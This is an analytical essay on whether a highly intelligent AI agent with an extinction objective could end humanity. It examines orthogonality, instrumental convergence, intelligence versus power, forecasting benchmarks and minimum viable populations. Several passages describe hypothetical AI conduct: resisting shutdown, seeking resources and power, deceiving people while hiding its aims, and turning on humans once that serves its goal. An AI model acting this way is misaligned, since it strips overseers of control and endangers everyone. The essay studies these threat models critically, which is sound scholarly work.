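# Could a highly intelligent agent with a harmful objective end humanity? What the argument needs besides intelligence

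## The claim and the argument behind it

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could lead to human extinction. Some claim that a highly capable AI agent could cause human extinction if its objective required it. An agent here is a system that chooses its actions to reach some outcome. Most writers have in mind a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

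The claim often goes by quickly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) needs a single sentence for it: superintelligent systems may turn out to want things that clash with there being humans on Earth, may therefore choose to get rid of them, and will be able to because of their "superior intelligence". Three questions hide in a sentence like that one:

- Could such an agent succeed?
- Would any agent have such an objective in the first place?
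- Does the danger come from the objective, or from the capability, meaning what the agent can do with the tools and resources it has?

Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and scattered, and then tried to disprove it. Such a project can't settle whether an AI with that aim will ever exist.

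The question about objective and capability is easy to miss because the claim puts both into one agent. An omnicidal agent (a person, group or machine that wants every human dead) threatens few people if it has no means of killing on that scale. But a machine with enormous means might end humanity without aiming to. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* allows for this in a parenthesis, which says the systems may end human existence "because they do not really care".

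### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Human extinction means the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that leaves any survivors is not extinction. Vermeer points out that killing 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Showing that an agent could kill 99.99 percent of people does not establish that it could kill the rest, who would probably be harder to reach.

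People often use the same name for extinction and two other outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish these outcomes from extinction and ask for separate evidence for each. One is civilizational collapse, which they define as a large and persistent decline in the organisations, technology, economies and institutions that sustain today's global civilization. Suppose an engineer proves that an AI system could bring down every country's power and communication networks at once. Very many people might die. But people live all over the planet and depend on those networks to very different degrees, so the engineer would still have to explain what would kill those who get by without them. Extinction could also happen without civilization collapsing first.

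Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's say over its own future, whether or not people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slow route to it, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable or more reliable. Each handover is reasonable on its own, but eventually people have no realistic way to take the decisions back. The population could be large, healthy and rich throughout, so proof that control was shifting in this way would not be evidence that anyone was going to die.

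Many authors in this literature count several outcomes together, so readers have to check the definitions. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) examine an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They count three outcomes as humanity's failure to survive: extinction, "near-extinction" (a drastically reduced population over thousands of years), and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude futures in which AI systems rule politically but people still run their private lives. A probability of doom in this sense therefore includes futures in which billions of people are alive. Cappelen and colleagues note that a stricter definition of doom gives a lower probability.

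### Objectives, and two theses about them

An objective is the outcome an agent tries to bring about, whether people gave the agent that objective or the agent acquired it in training. An agent pursues a final objective for its own sake and an instrumental objective because it helps with something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, illustrates the difference with plane tickets in *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Passengers buy tickets because they want to get somewhere and can't board a plane without one, not because they have a special drive to buy tickets.

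An extinction objective is one that an agent can meet only if no humans remain. The agent could want extinction for its own sake or as a step towards something else. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012), ends with an example of the second kind, an agent that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. It cooperates with people while it expects this to yield more decimals, and turns on them once it expects more from destroying the human species. The pi calculator would lose its reason to kill if killing no longer served its calculations, whereas an agent with extinction as its final objective would keep that reason in all circumstances.

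The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final objective, so a very intelligent agent could have an objective as strange as either of these. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* had already described ways in which an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's. Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in 2012, with examples such as an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Other definitions also include sound judgement about ends, and under those the thesis would be a different claim. He allows for some marginal exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

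In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky makes the thesis plausible by imagining an alien who credibly offers humanity a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips. They would research metals, plan factories and keep themselves fed. He then imagines an agent that does the same reasoning without payment, because it wants paperclips. On the weak form of the thesis, some such agent exists among all possible designs. On the strong form, the agent need not be twisted or handicapped in any way, and its task is exactly as hard as making paperclips.

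Both forms are about which agents can exist, not which ones people will build, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that the same space of designs also contains kind AIs. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version that is enough for most purposes. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even if a superintelligence could logically have a particular goal, giving it that goal may still be hard in practice, whether the goal is arbitrary or friendly to humans.

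The companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that many different objectives give an agent reason to seek the same means. It goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who gave the example of a chess-playing robot in a 2008 conference talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so any action that allows this scores very badly by its own goal. It therefore has reason to prevent being switched off, even though no one programmed it to want to survive. An agent also has reason to acquire resources, since space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

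Bostrom turned this into a general thesis and dropped the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The five convergent means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

Summaries of the thesis tend to drop its restrictions. Yudkowsky presents it as a default that holds for most goals, with exceptions, and not as a forecast of what laboratories will produce. He also warns that a strategy counts as convergent only if it beats the alternatives. For example, buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco fails this test because a $400 ticket would also get you there.

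In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that go by the name "instrumental convergence". The first is that certain means would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would in fact pursue those means. The third is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad uses himself as an example to show why these claims differ. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

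The arguments about the chess robot and the pi calculator depend on convergence, because only convergence connects those agents' harmless-looking goals with harm to people. An agent with an extinction objective already has a reason to harm people. Convergence would also give it reasons to pursue other aims, mainly staying in operation and gathering resources until the last person is dead, but having a reason to gather resources doesn't guarantee that it would get them.

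### The premises

The argument for the claim has five premises:

1. An agent far more intelligent than people is possible.
2. Such an agent could have an extinction objective.
3. Some pathway to extinction is physically open, a pathway being a sequence of feasible steps from the agent's starting position to the death of the last human being.
4. The agent could obtain whatever that pathway needs besides intelligence.
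5. Nobody could stop it in time.

Therefore such an agent could end humanity.

Intelligence appears only in the first premise, where it means only the cognitive ability to learn, reason, predict and plan. People usually support the premise about the objective with the orthogonality thesis. That premise applies wherever the objective comes from, whether a terrorist group directs the machine at humanity or the machine picked up the objective in training without anyone intending it.

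The fourth premise covers much of what remains. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind. It would have to set extinction as its objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough, and carry on once no people were left to support it. Only the objective belongs to premise 2; nearly all the rest is about means. The team concluded that all four are necessary, but an AI that had them might still fail for some other reason.

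Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways humanity might survive AI by which premise turns out to be false, and the same method can be applied to this list. For example, if no feasible steps lead to the deaths of the most isolated communities, premise 3 is false, and extra intelligence cannot help the agent because there is no route for it to find. If a route exists but requires factories that the agent has no way to control, premise 4 is false.

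The last three premises must also hold together, for the same agent on the same pathway, which the list does not state. For example, one pathway might need little equipment but leave survivors, while another might reach everybody but take years of construction in plain view. Each premise might then look true of some pathway, but the conclusion would not follow.

Better-known arguments about AI risk are meant to show more than this one. Thorstad sets out a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs as follows. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build agents with the intended objectives than agents with unintended objectives that still look attractive to deploy. Some agents with unintended objectives will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity is fully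 disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which Katja Grace and two co-authors wrote in 2024, similarly assumes that superhuman AI will arrive and that nobody takes special precautions, and concludes that the future is likely, by default, to be as bad as extinction.

Those arguments are about what will probably happen, so they need premises about incentives, training and the goals that AI systems tend to end up with. The argument about extinction needs none of these premises, but its conclusion is more demanding because it requires that every person dies. Carlsmith's conclusion would be true even if humans lived on without power, and Grace's would be true in any future as bad as extinction.

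The conclusion is also conditional. It concerns an agent that meets the description, and perhaps nobody will ever build one. Write *B* for the event that someone builds an agent of the required intelligence, *O* for its having an extinction objective, and *S* for its success. The probability of extinction by this route is then

P(*B*) × P(*O*, given *B*) × P(*S*, given *B* and *O*).

If all five premises are true, such an agent could succeed in at least some circumstances, but the last factor could still be one in two or one in a billion. The premises don't establish any value for the other two factors, because the first two premises are only that such an agent is possible and that it could have the objective. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise present their analysis of how AI might end humanity as a study of conditions, without estimating how likely extinction is.

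The word "could" in the fifth premise can also be read in two ways. On the strong reading, no government, company or rival AI system would be able to stop the agent, however early they noticed it or well they prepared. On the weaker reading, circumstances can arise in which they notice too late. The weaker reading is enough to conclude that an agent could end humanity. The claim that it could do so whenever it chose requires the strong reading, and the agent would have to be just as certain to have the means.

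## Intelligence, capability and power

The argument moves from a first premise about an agent's intelligence to a conclusion about what that agent could do to people. The size of that step depends on what "intelligence" means.

### Two definitions

Many AI researchers define intelligence by results. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed more than 70 definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). If that is what the word means, a very intelligent agent would succeed almost by definition. Anyone who doubts that an AI could end humanity then has to dispute the first premise, that such an agent can exist.

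It is only nearly true because of the words "a wide range". Legg and Hutter also turned their definition into a formula. The intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. The agent's body, tools and starting position all belong to the environment here. Some environments in the sum are hopeless, because the agent's actions have no effect there and the best agent does no better than the worst. An agent could therefore have the highest possible score and still fail, if its actual situation resembled one of those.

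In the first premise, "intelligence" has a narrower meaning, cognitive ability alone. An agent can have a great deal of that and very little else, so the claim that intelligence leads to success is empirical and needs its own evidence.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He could instead have defined it as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people are not the most skilled at this, and he notes that physicists do not run the world.

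I think that is a good objection to the definition and a weaker one to fears about superintelligence.

All of Patel's examples are human, and humans differ much less in intelligence from one another than a superintelligence would differ from them. Even if intelligence is only weakly linked to power among humans, the link could be strong across that larger gap.

Cognitive ability also isn't a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. A savant AI could be superhuman at mathematics but hopeless at judging whom to trust, so superhuman results in one field don't establish the first premise.

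### Whether the argument changes the meaning halfway

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk from AI depends on this ambiguity. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

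Müller and Cannon accept both the singularity claim and the orthogonality claim, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. People who defend the singularity claim imagine something like a human mind that is better at everything, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. People who defend orthogonality mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a goal that the agent never questions. Because the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

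Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both cases. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes they drop them. Even someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that far exceeds human minds should lack this ability, and they doubt that a mind with it could have just any goal.

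Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and they endanger nobody because they consider only moves. The chess computer in one of Omohundro's stories has to look beyond the board to work out that it would win more often with a bigger electricity supply or with its opponents out of the way. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous AI has to think like the general. They ask why it would not then also question whether its own goal is any good. They imagine a Go system that can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but supposedly cannot work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

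The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. On his account, the Go system can think about ethics at least as well as people can, but being able to consider a statement doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If an agent takes "better" to mean only "more games won", then the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is also false for that agent.

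Häggström also explains why reflection would usually leave a goal in place. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether it should pursue healthy ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, because that is the only standard it has at that moment. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might promise the machine a huge number of paperclips if it changes its goal and threaten to destroy it if it refuses. The machine would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

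Häggström admits that part of this is circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is one of the points in dispute. He says his reasoning would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers contest every part of it. Even if it held, people would be safe only if the true morality opposed human extinction, and Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments for the opposite view. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom, if pleasure is all that matters, a perfectly moral machine might rebuild human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

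Armstrong suggested a middle position to Häggström, in which reflection might lead agents from many starting points to a limited number of stable goals. An extinction objective would then last only if it was one of those goals.

Häggström has the stronger argument on whether an agent *could* end humanity. The premise about objectives requires only that some highly intelligent agent could have an extinction objective. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. To refute the premise, they would need to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent would revise an extinction objective before acting on it. So the argument can use "cognitive ability" throughout and remain valid. The objection is stronger against claims about what such agents would probably want, because a tendency to reflect might make some goals rarer than others.

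If defenders of the argument use "intelligence" in only one sense, however, they have more to show. Müller and Cannon's singularity claim already includes loss of control, but cognitive ability alone does not make an agent uncontrollable. Defenders have to show separately that cognitive ability would bring capability, and that capability would bring power, the ability to change the world as one wants despite resistance from others.

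### Why intelligence might bring power

Experts disagree sharply about where advanced AI will lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes those who expect it to give its first owner overwhelming power, those who expect it to escape control, and those who expect large economic changes without either outcome.

The usual argument that intelligence and power are closely connected compares humans with other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide how much forest is left for chimpanzees to live in. The chimpanzees cannot resist this and probably can't even understand what is happening. The human advantage therefore seems to be intelligence. If so, a mind as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees would have a similar advantage over humans.

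The comparison is mixed evidence about extinction. Humans have wiped out many species, often unintentionally, but they have also tried for centuries to get rid of rats, which are still abundant. Even for a more intelligent species, dominating another species is easier than killing every member of it.

Critics often object that nobody can describe how an AI would win. Yudkowsky and others answer with chess. A beginner who sits down against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. But the beginner can predict the result. In the Elo rating system, which chess federations use, a player rated *d* points above the opponent can expect to score

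1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. A lead of 800 rating points gives about 0.99. The answer is fair as far as it goes: the lack of a detailed story about how an agent would win isn't evidence that it would lose.

Chess ratings are based on thousands of earlier games played under the same rules, and no such record exists for contests between a superintelligence and humanity. Chess players also start with equal forces. A player left with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled the player is. An AI with brilliant plans and no means of carrying them out would be in a similar position, and the chess analogy gives no information about what means it would have.

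In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each were only about as capable as a human. Training such a system takes enormous computing power. He estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. If the copies shared an aim, humanity would face something more like a rival population than a single clever opponent.

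Patel objects that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, not one AI to outthink the world. A commenter on his essay replied that humans have to combine the talents of different people, while thousands of near-identical AI copies could pursue a common goal without having to be persuaded. This reply works if the copies share a goal and can communicate. It doesn't address who would supply the computers, and the copies would still need authority or trust whenever a plan required people.

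### Where human power came from

The timing of humans' rise to power weakens the comparison with chimpanzees. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans were not obviously more powerful than chimpanzees, though for much of that time they were probably about as intelligent as people are today. Most of the growth in human power came in the last few thousand years, and the fastest growth came after the Industrial Revolution began. Human brains changed little over this period, while the stock of tools, knowledge and institutions grew as each generation inherited it and added to it.

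The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view of AI on this observation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They propose replacing "intelligence" with "capability" and "power" in discussions of AI's impact, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors before technology, though their biology is nearly the same.

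Separating capability from power leaves two steps between better AI and disaster. Growing capability might give AI systems more power, and growing power might lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think people who worry about superintelligence give up too early on preventing the first step and rely entirely on giving powerful systems good objectives. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, with methods such as audits, monitoring, and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

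They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They see humans as special because of their ability to use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. In chess, a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system.

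The historical point refutes the simplest form of the animal analogy, in which a bigger brain leads directly to dominance, but it doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology and have built nothing comparable to a steam engine. Plausibly, humans needed a certain level of intelligence before they could begin accumulating technology, and that accumulation then produced most of their power.

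An AI system learns from what people have written down, so it acquires in months much of the knowledge that humanity took millennia to accumulate. It would also need access to the mines, power stations, bank accounts and courts that make this knowledge useful. Learning doesn't provide that access, so the premise that the system has the means to end humanity does not follow from the premise that it is highly intelligent.

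Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI and people with AI also assumes that the people's AI assistants work for them. If someone asks an AI system for help against a copy of itself with the same objective, the help may be worse than none. People would need tools that the hostile agent had not compromised.

### What thinking cannot speed up

Some knowledge comes only from experiments, and experiments take time. Suppose a research project lasts ten years and two of those go on waiting for cells to grow, metal to corrode or builders to finish a plant. An agent that did all the thinking in an instant would still need two years. More generally, if waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the time, and an agent does everything else *k* times as fast as people, it finishes

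1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

times as fast as they would. However large *k* becomes, the result stays below 1/*w*. With a fifth of the time spent waiting, the project can never go more than five times as fast.

An intelligent agent could make *w* smaller by choosing more informative experiments, running many in parallel, or replacing some with simulations where scientists already know the relevant laws well enough. So the formula limits the gains from faster thinking more tightly than the gains from better thinking. How much waiting remains depends on how many new experiments the plan needs, which may be hardly any if it uses existing technology and a great many if it depends on unfamiliar technology.

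Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to transform the economy, because people had to find uses for them and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as a further reason to expect slow change from AI. It is good evidence about how quickly AI will raise productivity, but it applies less well to a hostile agent, which would not need hospitals and law firms to adopt a new product.

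Prediction has a different kind of limit, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. In weather, the standard example, detailed forecasts stop being useful after about ten days. Suppose for simplicity that errors double every day. Instruments a thousand times more precise would then add about ten days of useful forecasts, and instruments a million times more precise would add about twenty. Each further day would require doubling the precision again. An agent can't avoid this limit by reasoning better, because its predictions start from measurements too.

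Unpredictability limits what an agent can foresee more than what it can do. People can't predict rain a month ahead, but they can build roofs to keep it out. A capable agent would look for plans that work in many possible futures and correct them as events unfold. To make those corrections, it would need continued access to the world so that it could keep observing and acting. A plan to cause extinction is also unusually sensitive to surprises, because it fails if even a few people survive somewhere the plan did not allow for.

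### Forecasting as a test

Given their view of human ability, Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world cognitive tasks at which AI can far outperform humans, as it has in chess. They make the testable prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They are especially confident about forecasting when AI is compared with teams of trained people who have simple automated tools.

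Their reason is that human forecasters are already close to what they call the irreducible error. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, makes the idea precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event's probability, given everything anyone could know, is *q*, and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

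(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A better forecaster can shrink the first term, but shrinking the second requires new information. If human forecasts are already close to *q*, even a superintelligence can improve on them only slightly.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, saw no reason to think humans are anywhere near the limit on how well events can be forecast. In a reply quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he argues that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. It would be a strange coincidence, he says, if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum.

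They reply that they never made the claim he attacks. They use "human ability" to mean what trained people can do with data and tools, not what brains can do unaided. The irreducible error can also change, since better polling lowers it, and AI may improve the performance of people as well as machines. They hypothesize that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information from the evidence.

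This answers the point about evolution but doesn't address Alexander's underlying doubt. The limit depends on the information a forecaster can use, and a machine that reads far more than any team may have more of it. Only results can settle whether that makes a practical difference.

The prediction looked likely to hold when it appeared. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified through forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. A forecaster who always gave 68 percent to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.10, and one who always gave 72 percent would score about 0.08. A later post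 from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that it would close in November 2026.

The gap closed somewhat sooner. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were probably level with the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Tetlock had said at a conference in June that AI might soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans", according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026).

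Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the matter, objected at once. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The latest systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. This is a serious weakness because the claimed difference is small.

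The questions also cover more than geopolitics. According to Epoch AI, a research group, some come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. On the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anybody improved on it. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest.

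*AIA Forecaster* (2025), an older paper, complicates that picture. It describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. However, averaging the system's forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. Its forecasts evidently contained information the traders had missed, so the traders had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy.

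Live tournaments are better evidence than retrospective tests, because people and machines answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. Several earlier papers claimed that AI had beaten top forecasters on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, questions their reliability because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

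Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, around the time of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question, their worst result so far. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points for spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the newest report, shows ten professionals ahead of the ten-bot team by 0.26 points. Results varied so much between questions that this lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

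A bot did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to a wider field. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he had changed his mind. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows a leaderboard with a bot first on 660.6 points and a human second on 620.6. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time.

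Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes meeting a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him. But people whose bots lost money are less likely to tell strangers about it, and a single run of profits is weak evidence of average accuracy. If bots do trade on that scale, market prices are no longer a purely human benchmark.

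The prediction still holds in December 2026, though only just. The best AI systems now match trained people, but they have not outperformed them in the fairest comparison, a live contest between teams. One tournament win over a mixed field isn't a meaningful lead over a professional team, and none of these contests tests geopolitics separately.

Both sides would also expect parity at this point. If human forecasters are near the limit, the bots' scores should level off at about the human level, whereas if Alexander is right, they should keep rising past it. The bots made up nearly 20 points per question in about a year, but the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether their progress has stopped or only paused. Future contests could settle this, provided the human team's tools stay simple. A team that may consult the best AI forecaster can always copy its answer,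 so no result could show that AI had outperformed the team.

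## What killing every human being would take

The premise that some pathway to extinction is physically possible depends on how many people there are, where they live and what keeps them alive. Those facts are the same whether a machine, a government or a doomsday cult makes the attempt.

### From 8 billion to none

About 8 billion people are alive today, and even an extremely deadly event would leave many of them:

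| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes, cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Diseases from Europe killed about 90 percent of the Indigenous people of the Americas. A worldwide disaster that killed the same share of people today would leave about 800 million alive.

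Killing 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. By one useful measure, that is less than half the task. Reducing the population from 8 billion to one would take almost ten successive cuts of 90 percent, and a 99.99 percent death toll equals only four. The later cuts involve far fewer people, but these people survived the earlier ones, often because they live in remote places, avoid outsiders or have good protection.

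A simple model gives an idea of how thorough the killing would have to be. Suppose each of *N* people survives with probability *s*, independently of everyone else. The probability that nobody survives is

(1 − *s*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Ns*).

If each of 8 billion people independently has a chance *s* of surviving, *s* must be about one in 11.5 billion for there to be an even chance that everyone dies. If *s* is one in 10,000, the chance of extinction is effectively zero.

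Neighbours drink the same water and catch the same infections, so whole communities tend to live or die together. It therefore makes more sense to count groups that have no contact with one another than to count individuals. Suppose there are 100 such groups, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of wiping out any one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of wiping out all 100 is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. For an even chance of wiping out all 100, the attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance against each.

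But if a single cause affects all 100 groups in the same way, they survive or die together, and the attacker's chance of killing everybody could be as high as 90 percent. Living far apart protects people against anything that has to reach them, but does little against a change in something they all depend on, such as a bearable temperature.

A remote group must also be self-sufficient to survive. The crew of an Antarctic station in winter is very isolated, but it lives on food and fuel that ships and aircraft bring. Fishers or farmers on a remote island may be easier to reach but much better able to live without outside supplies. The hardest people to kill would be those who have little contact with outsiders and need nothing from them. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly writes that extinction would require a catastrophe to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live and leave any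 survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

### How small a group could recover

An attempt that missed some people could still end the species later if too few survived to have healthy descendants. Biologists call this threshold the minimum viable population. According to *Extinction in population dynamics*, a widely accepted definition is the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years despite foreseeable fluctuations. Both numbers are conventions. In the paper's model, no finite refuge is large enough to make survival certain once random fluctuations are included.

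Inbreeding is one danger for a small population. Conservation biologists often use the "50/500 rule", under which, as The Conversation explains, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harm to health and fertility from inbreeding, and 500 to keep the ability to evolve as conditions change. Effective size is the number of people who contribute to the next generation's genes, under idealised assumptions, and is usually well below the number of people alive.

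Both figures follow from a standard result in genetics. A population of effective size *Nₑ* loses a fraction 1/(2*Nₑ*) of its genetic diversity in each generation, so after *t* generations it still has

(1 − 1/(2*Nₑ*))^*t*

of what it started with. With generations of 25 years, 1,000 years is 40 generations. A population with an effective size of 50 would keep about 67 percent of its diversity over that time, and one with an effective size of 500 would keep about 96 percent.

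Most of the estimates made specifically for humans come from planning for spaceships whose crews would live and die on board for generations. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018) arrives at a minimum crew of 98 by simulating a crew under strict rules about who may have children with whom. The paper compares this with an earlier estimate of 150 to 180 by Moore and one of 14,000 to 44,000 by Smith.

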